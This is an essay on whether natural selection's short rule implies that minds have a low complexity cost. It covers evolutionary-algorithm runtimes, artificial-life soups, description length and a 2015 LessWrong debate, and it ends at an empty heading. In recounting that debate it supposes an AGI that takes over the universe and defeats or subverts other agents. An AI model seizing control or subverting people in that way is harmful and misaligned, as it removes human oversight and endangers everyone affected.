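# Natural selection as a physical optimiser, and what its simplicity says about the cost of producing minds

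## Natural selection and the argument from its simplicity

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how many copies of themselves they leave. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings, and biologists still regard it as the source of eyes, wings and nervous systems, including human brains. The rule fits in a few sentences. Some people conclude that minds in general, including artificial ones, should have a low "complexity cost", because such a short rule produced the human mind without foresight. Others answer that the rule contributed little by itself, and that the rest came from a planet's worth of physics running for billions of years. Much of this dispute depends on what "cost" means, and the word can mean at least four different things.

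### The rule

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) traces the most common summary of natural selection to the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions in 1970. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

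Suppose some wolves in a population have longer legs than others. The long-legged wolves catch more deer, so they are better fed and raise more pups, and the pups inherit the long legs. After a few dozen generations, the average wolf has longer legs. If the pups did not inherit leg length, every generation would start again from the same mix. If all the wolves had legs of the same length, there would be no mix to change, and if leg length made no difference to the number of pups, the mix would shift only by chance. The longer legs also have to cause the extra pups. If a wolf outbreeds its neighbours because lightning struck them, that is not selection for any trait. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural selection includes this causal link in its statement of the principle, and still calls the bare bones of Darwin's theory "elegantly simple".

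The process is also a cycle, as the newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out: describe one round, add that the round repeats, and the description is complete. That makes it easy to turn into a computer program. The barest version has one parent and one child, and researchers who study such programs call it the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm:

```
x = a random string of n bits
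repeat:
    y = a copy of x
    flip each bit of y with probability 1/n
    if f(y) >= f(x), replace x with y
```

The loop copies a string, mutates the copy, tests it and decides whether to keep it. The test uses a fitness function, f, which gives every string a score. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* describes how engineers use larger versions of this loop, with whole populations of candidate designs, to work on robots, drugs and transport systems.

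### A hundred bits

Suppose the string is 100 bits long and its fitness is the number of ones in it. There are 2^100 such strings, about 10^30, and exactly one is all ones. How many copies does the loop have to test before it reaches that one?

A random 100-bit string starts with about 50 zeros, and each copy flips one bit on average. When 40 zeros remain, the chance that a copy corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about 40/(e × 100), where e is about 2.718, so an improvement occurs about once in seven trials. When one zero remains, the wait is about 270 trials. For a string of n bits, the waits from n zeros down to one add up to e·n·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is roughly e·n·ln n. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) proves its bound from the same observation, that the expected progress per trial is at least the number of remaining zeros divided by e·n.

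For n = 100 the formula gives about 1,250 trials. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014) also worked out the smaller terms in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) lists these terms, the largest of which is −1.8925n, and including them lowers the expected number to about 1,070. So the loop finds one string in 10^30 after testing about a thousand.

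The same reasoning answers the old creationist objection that there are too many possible protein sequences to try. A medium-sized human protein has about 300 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, so there are indeed 20^300 possible sequences. But evolution kept partial successes and varied them; as Quanta Magazine notes, it did not draw sequences at random.

The same loop becomes far slower if the all-ones string has fitness 1 and every other string has fitness 0. A string with 99 ones then scores no better than a string with none, so the test in the last line accepts every copy until the right one turns up. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes the result as an undirected random walk over all the strings. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, reports that this "needle" problem takes an expected 1.58 × 2^n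 trials, approximately, or 2 × 10^30 for 100 bits. Blind guessing needs only about 1.3 × 10^30, because more than a third of the loop's copies have no mutation and testing them is wasted. At a billion tests a second, the loop would solve the count-the-ones problem in about a millionth of a second and the needle problem in over four thousand times the present age of the universe.

The loop can do even worse. Suppose fitness rises with the number of ones, as before, except that the all-zeros string has the highest score. The loop will almost always climb to all ones and stay there until a copy flips all 100 bits at once. The expected time for such "trap" problems is of the order of n^n, which is 10^200 here. Hwang and colleagues remark that searching through every string would need only 2^n.

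These cases differ in what biologists call the fitness landscape, which assigns reproductive success to each genotype and counts genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. The landscape for count-the-ones is a single smooth hill, while the needle's is a flat plain with one spike. The rule was the same in each case, so the difference between a thousand trials and 10^30 comes from the landscape.

This affects whether natural selection counts as an optimiser, meaning a process that reliably moves a system from many starting points towards states that rank high on some measure. The loop is clearly an optimiser on the smooth hill, but on the flat plain it is a random walk. Whether it is an optimiser therefore depends on both the rule and the landscape, so anyone who says that "natural selection is a simple optimiser" has already assumed something about landscapes.

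### Selection without a fitness function

Somebody wrote the program's f, but nobody wrote one for nature. Richard Dawkins, who used a similar program in the 1980s to breed a line of *Hamlet* from random letters, warned his readers that the program compared each phrase with a distant target, and that life has no such target. Organisms either survive and reproduce or they don't, and what biologists call fitness is a summary of those outcomes. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a paper that treats evolution as a universal algorithm, describes selection as "not a reward but a physical consequence".

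Physics therefore carries out every test. A computer can score a bit string by adding up 100 digits, but scoring a wolf takes the wolf's whole life, with its fleeing deer, winters, parasites, broken bones and other wolves, all of which obey physical law down to the last molecule. The deer are evolving too, so the test changes over time. The pseudocode represents all of this with the single letter f, and much of the argument over simplicity is about whether to count the resources needed to evaluate f.

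A commenter on the LessWrong post *Series of absurd upgrades in nature's great search* goes further and says "there is no algorithm or optimizer at all, only one long aimless physics sim". That seems right about a forest, where nothing stores or executes the five lines. But selection can still be an optimiser, since the definition above depends only on where a system reliably ends up. Eliezer Yudkowsky takes roughly this position in Read the Sequences' *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He describes an optimisation process as one that hits very small targets in a large space of possibilities, and counts both natural selection and human intelligence as examples, though he says the description is an approximation in both cases. The commenter's point still matters for what it takes to produce minds, because if the five lines are a summary that people made of a physical process, their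 shortness may reflect the summary more than the process.

### Four costs

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. That program can be far shorter than the object. Quanta Magazine mentions a 133-character program that prints the first 15,000 digits of pi, so about a thousand bits of code produce some 50,000 bits of digits.

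A program's running time is the number of sequential steps it takes to produce its output. A very short program can run for a very long time.

Physical computation is the total amount of calculation that a physical system performs, or that a computer would have to perform to do the same job. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s (FLOP per second) is the rate at which a system performs them. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. People often confuse the total with the rate, and for evolution, which has run for about 10^17 seconds, this produces an error of about 17 orders of magnitude.

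Difficulty of search is the number of candidates a process has to test before it finds one that works. The literature on evolutionary algorithms confusingly calls this number "runtime". *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) defines it as the number of fitness evaluations up to the first optimal solution. The 1,070 trials above measure difficulty of search in this sense, but not how much work each test takes.

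A bicycle lock with four dials illustrates the difference between description length, running time, physical computation and search. The combination has a short description of four digits, or about 13 bits. A thief who tries one code a second has a running time of up to 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Ten thieves with ten identical locks can split the codes and finish in 17 minutes, but the total physical computation is the same because together they still turn the dials as many times. The search takes up to 10,000 tries, or up to 40 if the lock is badly made and each dial clicks at the right digit.

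In the 100-bit example too, a landscape can be short to describe but hard to search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that a needle landscape has a very short description, which only has to state that it is a needle and where the needle is. For 100-bit strings, that takes at most 100 bits plus a constant, while a landscape with random scores would typically take more than 2^100 bits to write down. Yet the needle landscape is about as hard to search as a landscape can be without leading the loop away from the best string, because, as *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) explains, testing one string gives no information about where to look next.

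### The simplicity argument

The clearest statement of the thought behind the argument comes from the computer scientist Jeff Clune. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposes that researchers stop assembling artificial intelligence part by part and look for an algorithm that generates it, and his main evidence that this can work is that it already has. The "extremely simple algorithm of Darwinian evolution", he writes, ultimately produced human intelligence, which makes it an existence proof. David Chalmers and Hans Moravec have also argued from evolution to the feasibility of machine intelligence. Stripped down, and stated more boldly than Clune states it, the inference from simplicity runs like this:

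1. Natural selection is simple.
2. Natural selection produced minds.
3. A product costs no more than the process that makes it.
4. So minds are cheap.

The argument works only if "simple", "costs" and "cheap" refer to the same cost throughout. It is not obvious that any one of the four costs would make it work.

Premise 1 is about description length. The loop above takes five lines, and real selection, with its sexes and chromosomes, takes more, though perhaps not much more. Even on this measure Yudkowsky hedges, writing in another Read the Sequences essay that natural selection, "though not simple, is simpler than a human brain". By other measures, such as running time and computation, the premise looks false or at least unsupported. Natural evolution took billions of years, and Clune himself says that it took "unfathomable amounts of computation".

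Premise 2 is a statement about history and needs no notion of cost, but it must correctly identify what produced minds, which was selection acting on particular replicators, on a particular planet, under particular physical laws. Clune acknowledges this when he says that evolution was "paired with the correct conditions". Of the three lines of research he recommends, he considers the automatic generation of learning environments the hardest. So even a strong supporter of the approach expects much of the difficulty to lie outside the rule.

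Premise 3 is nearly a theorem for description length, because if some program outputs a thing, the shortest program that outputs it cannot be longer. The premise still sounds wrong at first. Yudkowsky finds the anatomy of a whole cat immensely more complicated than "mutate, recombine, reproduce", and most people would surely agree. But the intricate cat may still have a short description, just as the digits of pi do. The program has to be complete, though. It must contain the physics and the starting conditions as well as the rule, and it must output the mind, not a whole world with a mind somewhere inside it. *Complexity and Intelligence* illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed figure that comes from one very simple equation. The whole figure takes few bits to specify, but one particular swirl takes more, because the description has to include its location.

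For running time and physical computation, premise 3 is true but gives the argument very little support. The amount evolution used is an upper bound on the minimum needed to produce a mind. That bound is astronomically high, so the minimum could be small but need not be. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection takes millions of years over a complex new design, while human programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, so there may well be ways to produce a mind with less time or computation. But that would be a fact about engineers, which the shortness of natural selection's rule does not establish.

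If "the process" means the rule, premise 3 is false for difficulty of search. The same five lines reach the all-ones string after a thousand trials on one landscape and after 10^30 on another, so we cannot infer a limit on the number of trials from the five lines alone. An argument for such a limit has to rely on the landscape on which minds evolved, or on the fact that the search succeeded at least once.

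When people hear that minds are easy to produce, they probably care about this last requirement and about physical computation. Someone who wonders how soon engineers will build a mind, or how often minds evolve on other planets, isn't asking how many bits it would take to describe one. A mind could have a description of only a few thousand bits and still be very hard to find by search.

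## What an evolving system needs besides the rule of selection

The rule of natural selection is simple, as the simplicity argument says, but a population needs more than the rule to evolve. Evolution also requires something that copies itself, a way for the copies to differ, a process that turns those differences into bodies or behaviour, and surroundings in which the differences matter. Physics and chemistry provided all of this on Earth, but a programmer has to provide it in a computer, so experiments with evolving programs give some idea of how much the rule leaves out.

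### Three views of selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in Read the Sequences that natural selection is a real optimiser and a very simple one. He separates the process from the things it optimises, such as cats. Selection shaped cats over billions of years, but nothing had shaped selection itself before it "basically just started happening one day in a tidal pool somewhere", and a process that starts by accident is unlikely to be intricate. This is a good argument about the earliest selection, but it is weaker for the selection that produced brains some three billion years later, because by then evolution had changed the mechanisms it worked with.

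Selection can be an optimiser even if it is only physics, just as a marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom from almost any starting point without running an algorithm. The opposite view, that there is only physics and no optimiser, is a stronger objection to calling selection "simple". If there is no separate algorithm, then the whole physical system produced minds, and the simplicity argument has to be about that whole system.

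Others accept that selection is a physical process but object to calling it a dumb, slow algorithm. A programmer can replace a slow genetic algorithm with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but nobody can replace natural selection, because it includes every effect that feeds back into whether a stored configuration persists. Even a cleverer algorithm would run on hardware, and selection would act on both the hardware and the code. On this view, variation doesn't have to be blind either, since bacteria take up DNA that already worked in other bacteria.

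It seems right that we can't swap selection out of the world, but we can still compare it with other processes by counting the trials it needed to produce an eye or a brain and asking whether another method would need fewer. The view also makes it harder to claim that selection is simple, because a five-line loop describes a smaller share of selection as the word covers more of the world.

### Does selection maximise fitness?

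If selection optimises anything, fitness is the obvious candidate. LessWrong's *Evolution* calls relative reproductive fitness a "single clear criterion". The biologist Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to express this idea mathematically by linking the equations for changing gene frequencies to the mathematics of an agent choosing its best option. Roughly, selection has nothing left to change among organisms' choices if and only if every organism already makes the choice that maximises its fitness.

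But selection can make a whole population less fit. Suppose some microbes secrete an enzyme that digests food outside the cell. Making the enzyme costs a microbe one offspring, and the extra food is worth three offspring in total, spread evenly over the population. If a microbe would otherwise leave 10 offspring, and a fraction p of the population secretes the enzyme, then:

- a secretor leaves 9 + 3p offspring
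- a non-secretor leaves 10 + 3p
- the average is 10 + 2p

Non-secretors always do better than secretors, so the proportion of secretors, p, falls. In a population that starts with 99% secretors, the average number of offspring falls from 11.98 to nearly 10. Average fitness drops by about a sixth even though selection favours the fitter variant in every generation. If both variants had fewer offspring to begin with, the population could die out, and Read the Sequences notes that gene pools can evolve to extinction.

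The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that Grafen's links do not establish a general law of maximisation, and that biologists should instead look for the conditions under which selection optimises particular traits. Samir Okasha, another philosopher of biology, has raised the problem that the microbes illustrate. When an organism's fitness depends on what others do, the fitness landscape changes as the population evolves, and there may be no fixed peak to climb.

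The biologist Stanley Salthe points out in *Natural Selection in Relation to Complexity* (2008) that the simplest models follow one trait, while an organism has many. If selection removed 10% of a population for each of 50 independent traits, only about half a percent would survive. Salthe proposes "soft" selection, which removes the organisms that are worst overall until the rest fit the available space. This avoids the heavy losses, but selection then improves reproduction as a whole, so it is hard to say that it optimised beaks or legs. He concludes that selection theory cannot by itself explain why organisms became more complex.

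Relative fitness is a clear criterion only in a thin sense, because whatever spreads had the higher relative fitness. That is true of the microbes even as they decline. For selection to be an optimiser in a sense that would help explain minds, the fitness landscape has to stay stable for long enough and slope in a useful direction.

### Getting a replicator

The rule also doesn't explain where the first self-copying thing comes from, and early experiments didn't address that question. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes one of them, Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, for a virtual computer, and let its mutating descendants compete for processor time and memory. Some became parasites on other programs, and some lived in symbiosis.

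In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without a replicator. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs were written in BFF, an extension of a minimal language called Brainfuck, in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each epoch, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, then split the pair and returned both halves to the soup. There was no fitness function. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs.

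The team credited this mainly to programs modifying one another, since replicators took over about as often when there were no random mutations. Two of the same researchers have since revised that explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator when it first appears, before it has spread. They then compared the soup with simply drawing programs at random:

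| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 made more common | 94,000 |

Interaction lets a replicator spread, but it is no special help in finding one. The last two rows also show how much a little knowledge helps. The value 64 is useful because each program is 64 bytes long, so a copying instruction can use it to find where the neighbouring program begins. People who knew what a replicator looks like adjusted the odds, which made the search about 300 times shorter than with plain random bytes.

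The choice of language can matter far more than that. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, even after billions of executions. Replicators are possible there, and one that the team wrote by hand spread quickly. But their shortest was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. A particular string of 25 bytes turns up about once in 10^60 random draws. Other strings may work too, which would improve the odds, but evidently not enough. Before anything copies itself, there is no selection to guide the search, so the chance of finding the first replicator depends on how short it is.

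### From genes to bodies

All these experiments also had a fixed interpreter, which isn't part of the rule of selection. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the BFF soup relies on one, a program that reads each byte and carries out the matching instruction. Without it the bytes would do nothing. In living things, the chemistry of cells and the growth of the embryo serve as the interpreter.

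The physicist Stephen Wolfram has used cellular automata to study what such a mapping contributes. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells that all change colour together, according to a table that gives each cell's next colour from its present colour and its neighbours'. Drawing each new row under the last one produces a picture. In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* (2024), the table represents the genes and the picture represents the body. With three colours, 26 entries in the table can vary and each has two alternatives, so there are 52 possible mutations. Wolfram started from a table under which every pattern dies immediately. He changed one entry at a time and kept the change unless the pattern then died sooner or went on for ever.

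This loop is almost the same as the one that finds a string of 100 ones, but it uses a different test. It found elaborate patterns that lasted 107, 162 and 723 steps before dying out. Wolfram's earlier book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), however, reported that none of his step-by-step searches for programs with complex behaviour had ever succeeded, and he suspected that selection mostly makes organisms avoid complexity.

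Much of the elaborate structure seems to come from the automata rather than from selection. Wolfram also searched exhaustively through a family of two billion two-colour tables and found that the patterns with long but finite lives were intricate. Selecting for such lifetimes was enough to produce intricacy, because simple patterns in that family either die early or never die.

The source of variation mattered as much as the mapping. In the two-colour family, some patterns last up to 308 steps, but single mutations from the starting table never lead to any that last more than one step. When Wolfram allowed only left-right symmetric tables, so that some mutations changed two entries at once, evolution could reach a pattern that lasted 65 steps, the longest in the symmetric family. Mutations with no effect on lifetime were also essential. When he accepted only mutations that increased lifetime,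 evolution in the three-colour version stopped after one mutation.

### A supply of problems

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much the surroundings matter. They used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs receive extra processor time for carrying out logical operations. The hand-written ancestor had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. The hardest operation, EQU, finds the positions at which two 32-bit numbers agree. To perform it, a program must combine at least five uses of the only logic instruction available. Performing EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32, while eight easier operations each multiplied it by between 2 and 16.

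When the researchers rewarded all nine operations, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they stopped rewarding one or two of the easier operations, it evolved in 124 of 360. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50. The rule of selection was the same throughout. No particular easier operation had to be rewarded, but some did, and in this case people had arranged the operations in order of difficulty and chosen the rewards.

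In the population that the team followed most closely, EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes, 18 of which were harmful. One of the harmful changes more than halved the program's fitness, and EQU appeared at the next step. When the researchers reversed this change in the first program that could perform EQU, the program lost the ability. A loop with one parent and one child, which rejects every copy that scores worse, would have discarded the change, but in a population a poor variant can survive long enough to have offspring.

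Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, kept the idea of rewarded tasks but dropped the handmade ancestor. They spread 524,288 random 32-byte programs over 32 grids, each with its own polynomial to calculate. The programs ran on a simulated Z80, a 1970s microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. A program that calculated its polynomial correctly was much more likely to interact with another program, but the system never copied it, so it had to contain its own code for copying itself.

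Access to solutions from easier tasks helped more than extra trials or partial credit did. Populations on isolated grids never got beyond linear polynomials. When 5% of interactions were with a program from anywhere in the soup, populations also solved harder polynomials, because solutions to easy tasks spread to grids with harder ones and evolved further there. Runs that gave a single task the whole population, 32 times as many programs as before, solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference.

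Living things face varied problems from one another and from the weather, without anyone having to list them. A programmer who wanted the same variety would have to use computation to produce it.

### Machinery that evolved along the way

Evolution can also improve the copying mechanism it depends on. The first replicators in the Z80 soup copied themselves two bytes at a time, using instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because a program had no room left for arithmetic. The number rose again when later replicators appeared that needed only a few bytes of instructions to copy everything. Cicala and colleagues found that these compact replicators also withstood mutations better, and that the pressure to solve tasks made them take over sooner. Engineers had helped here as well, because the Z80 has a built-in instruction for copying a block of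 memory. Without that instruction and similar ones, a copying loop evolved instead, but it took over much more slowly.

DNA may have made a similar difference in the history of life. Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* points out that DNA copies information more accurately than whatever came before it, which allows organisms to store more. Long genomes were not possible until more accurate copying had evolved. Suppose a primitive replicator gets one letter in a hundred wrong. It will copy a 100-letter genome perfectly about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), but a 10,000-letter genome only about 2 times in 10^44. With one error in a billion letters, roughly the rate in modern cells, even a billion-letter genome has a 37% chance of being copied perfectly.

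Sex allows a single offspring to inherit two useful mutations that arose in different members of a population. In an asexual population, the descendants of those members compete, and one mutation usually disappears unless it happens again among the winners. Bodies made of many specialised cells made another large range of designs possible. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) describes a view on which organisms create mechanisms, such as language, that make later evolution more open-ended. Language lets people pass on what they learn, which would otherwise be lost when they died, as a cat's learning is.

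Yudkowsky doesn't think these upgrades make selection complicated. He says in Read the Sequences that in the first ten minutes a smart programmer would think of bundling genes together, separating stored information from moving parts and mixing genes at random. He may be right that these ideas can be stated briefly, but organisms had to find chemistry that made them work, and sex seems to have appeared only after life had existed for roughly two billion years. Because the process itself produced these upgrades, they add to its running time and to the search, but not to the description length of what started it.

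Experiments have not yet captured this very well. Wolfram tried splicing pairs of automaton tables together, as a simple form of sex, and saw no substantial difference from mutation alone. Knierim and colleagues still believe living things benefit greatly from recombination, but they say interaction between BFF programs is a poor model of it and finding a good one is an open problem.

### Where the novelty ran out

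Artificial-life researchers call a process "open-ended evolution" if it keeps producing new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. They have not agreed on a more exact definition. *TerraLingua* (2026) explains that this is partly because most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what they will measure, and an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated.

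Self-replication does not guarantee open-ended evolution. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) examined 262,144 cellular automaton rules and found a correlation of −0.002 between whether a rule supports self-replication and its score for open-endedness. The score is an AI model's rating of how visually novel the patterns are, so it may miss the kind of novelty that matters to evolution. Still, the result gives no support to the idea that everything else follows once something starts to copy itself.

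So far the experiments have levelled off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe Tierra's results after its handmade start as limited but interesting. Their own soups produced successive generations of replicators, some of which competed for a long time, but the replicators mostly got better at copying and didn't start doing anything else. In Avida, the population that Lenski's team followed was performing all nine rewarded operations by the end, so it had no more rewarded operations to discover. Salthe doubts that even this counts as growing complexity, because in his view the programs had gained more genes for the same two functions, copying themselves and capturing energy.

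Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of biological complexity*, define the complexity of a genome as the amount of information it stores about its environment. On that definition, a fixed list of nine rewards limits how complex a genome can become, because a genome can't store more information about its environment than the environment contains. Wolfram's automata also have a limit, since any finite set of tables has a longest finite lifetime. Cicala and colleagues attribute the limit in the Z80 soup to the 32-byte cap on programs and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a task. With 64 grids instead of 32, evolution did reach sixth-degree polynomials.

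In several of these cases the limit was something the designers had fixed, and in the Z80 soup, enlarging the world moved it. That is mildly encouraging for people who hope to evolve minds in a computer, since they can build larger worlds. But it counts against crediting the rule of selection with what evolved, because moving the limit did not require changing the rule.

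## The description length of an evolved mind

A larger simulated world takes more computation to run, but its description is hardly any longer. A program for a grid of 10^100 cells can differ from one for a grid of 100 cells only in the number it contains, and "10^100" is only six characters long. The simplicity argument is strongest here, because if a short program can produce all the surroundings that evolution needs, the minds that evolve there may have short descriptions too.

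### The shortest program

In symbols, the description length of a thing x relative to a computer U is

K_U(x) = the length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

The subscript is there because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) gives the standard reason why the choice of language has only a limited effect. If U and V are both universal computers, some fixed program u makes V imitate U, so that V(up) = U(p) for every program p. So K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the length of u, which is the same for every x.

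Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, illustrates this with a deliberately awkward version of the programming language Python, in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters instead of 22. But Python has a command, exec, that runs any quoted text as a program. Typing exec in the awkward way and then quoting the ordinary program takes 66 characters. This trick adds about 44 characters to any Python program, regardless of its length.

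The constant can be large, though. The definition allows a computer with a built-in instruction that prints the complete state of one particular brain, and relative to that computer the brain's description is one instruction long. A claim that minds have short descriptions is therefore meaningful only relative to a computer that wasn't designed with minds in view.

Description length is also uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the shortest program for every x. Any program that outputs x gives an upper limit on x's description length, but it is usually impossible to prove that no shorter program exists.

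The definition also ignores running time, which Levin complexity includes. As Xu points out, a program that repeats something more times can be shorter than one that repeats it fewer times, if the larger number is easier to write down. For example, "run for 10^200 steps" is a shorter instruction than "run for" followed by an arbitrary 50-digit number.

### The 2015 exchange

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a program that defines an artificial biology, makes 10^44 organisms compete over many generations and prints the winner. The number is an estimate of how many creatures have ever lived on Earth. The winner may look intricate, but its shortest description can't be longer than the program.

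In September 2015, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether God is a simple hypothesis turned into a dispute over the same idea. One participant had argued that a benevolent creator is a complicated hypothesis, because nobody knows a short program that picks out agents and their preferences. A defender of theism replied with an argument that ran roughly as follows:

1. The universe has a short description.
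2. Somebody in it will probably develop an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which will take over the universe.
3. So the AGI has a short description, namely "run this universe for long enough".
4. The AGI must be good at detecting agents, because it has to defeat or subvert them.
5. So detecting agents has a short description.

Steps 1 to 3 give the strongest form of the simplicity argument. Nobody has to describe selection, a planet or a brain, because they all appear when the program runs.

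Critics replied that simple laws can produce very complicated states, and that running a universe until minds develop is different from specifying those minds. This objection is right if the universe involves chance or had an intricate beginning, but mostly wrong if the laws are deterministic and the starting state is simple. In that case, the laws, the starting state and the number of steps t determine the state after t steps. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, so describing the state after 10^200 steps takes only about 665 bits more than describing the starting state, however disordered the later state looks. One critic argued from the second law of thermodynamics that the universe's description length must grow over time. In a deterministic universe it can grow, but only by about log₂ t bits. Yudkowsky's claim that the description length of a closed system can never increase is slightly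 too strong for the same reason, since a program that outputs the state at one moment must include the information about when to stop.

The main critic also asked where in the universe the AGI was. The defender thought there was no need to specify a location, because the AGI would fill the universe and one could point at all of it. The critic answered that the machinery that detects agents would presumably be a small part of the whole, and that singling it out would take many bits.

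The defender proposed asking the AGI whether something is an agent by writing the question, in the AGI's own language, directly into the simulation. The critic doubted that the AGI would answer just because someone asked, or that an AGI alone in its universe would need a language. The defender called the proposal a non-constructive existence proof. Some pattern of cells might well make the AGI answer, but the dispute was about the pattern's length, and it need not be short. The defender also expected the AGI to have a short name for agents, since it would use the concept often. But a short name doesn't imply a short definition, and no one has defined "justice" in a few bits even though the word is short.

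The critic's last objection was that an AGI that powerful could also recognise any other kind of pattern, so the argument would make every concept simple. This objection works against the defender but not against the method. Suppose it takes 5,000 bits to specify the universe, the AGI's location and a way to question it. Then any concept the AGI understands can be described in at most 5,000 bits plus the length of the question. A 50-bit concept is still simpler than a 500-bit one. Only concepts that would otherwise take more than 5,000 bits get shorter descriptions, and it's not absurd that many of them do.

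### Adding up the parts

The dispute becomes clearer if we write out the program that is supposed to produce a mind:

```
world = the starting state
repeat t times:
    world = the next state of world, according to the laws
region = the part of world at a given address
print decode(region)
```

The length of this program is an upper limit on the mind's description length:

K(mind) ≤ K(laws) + K(starting state | laws) + K(address | laws, starting state) + K(read-out | all of these) + c

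The vertical bar means "given", the address includes the time t, and the read-out is the decoding rule. The constant c covers the code that joins the program's parts and the bits that mark where each part ends. The address and the read-out make up the location cost.

Wei Dai uses nearly the same sum, with a single "pointer" in place of the address and read-out, in a comment that Wyeth (2025) quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Hutter (2009) had already argued in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a complete theory has to include the observer's location as well as the laws of the universe, because theories that postulate ever larger worlds eventually predict nothing. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the resulting rule, which is to minimise the combined length of the laws and the instructions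 for finding the observer.

A description's length has to include both the program and the address that locates the object in the program's output. A very short program can print every possible string of letters, including every novel that anyone will ever write. But finding a particular novel in that output requires an address about as long as the novel, so the short program saves almost nothing. A simulated universe would give a shorter description of a mind than this method does only if its laws made minds much more common than they are among random patterns.

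*Complexity and Intelligence* supposes that the laws of physics take 500 bits to describe, though nobody knows the final laws. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, the simulated world that the 2015 critic used as an example, are fully known. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and *The Simple World Hypothesis* lists four rules: a live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours, survives if it has two or three, and dies if it has more, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. Xu mentions programs for the game that take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language.

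The starting state could easily take more bits to describe than everything else. A truly random board of 10^100 cells takes 10^100 bits. The 2015 critic avoided this by allowing a short rule to fill the board with a random-looking pattern. We don't know whether our universe began in a state with a short description.

Nobody has shown that minds would evolve on such a board, either. One commenter on *The Simple World Hypothesis* notes that Life can simulate any computable universe if it has enough space, but this only shows that some starting boards contain minds. An engineer might have to design those boards cell by cell. The numbers below rest on the assumption that minds would evolve on a random-looking board of this size.

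### The address

The critic imagined running a board "of size 10^100" for 10^200 ticks. If the board has 10^100 cells, then there are 10^100 × 10^200 = 10^300 combinations of a cell and a moment. A string of n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities, so the address of any one of them takes

log₂(10^300) = 300 × 3.3219 ≈ 997 bits,

or about 125 bytes. A mind would occupy more than one cell. To mark out a rectangle at a single moment we need a second corner, which adds 332 bits and makes about 1,330.

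The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, so writing it out without compression takes about six billion bits. The address is six million times shorter. This comparison understates the difference, because producing a mind also takes a cell to interpret the genome, a womb and, for an adult mind, years of learning.

Coordinates are short because their length grows with the logarithm of the number of possible locations. If the universe were twice as large, they would be one bit longer.

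That seems to conflict with *Complexity and Intelligence*, where Yudkowsky says that finding Earth in the universe would take about as much information as specifying the position of every atom on it. But he is counting all the branches of a quantum universe, in which slightly different Earths exist side by side. If there were 10^(10^50) branches, choosing one would take about 3 × 10^50 bits. His estimate is for finding this exact Earth, with every atom where it is. Finding a planet with some mind on it would take far fewer bits, if such planets are at all common.

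### The read-out

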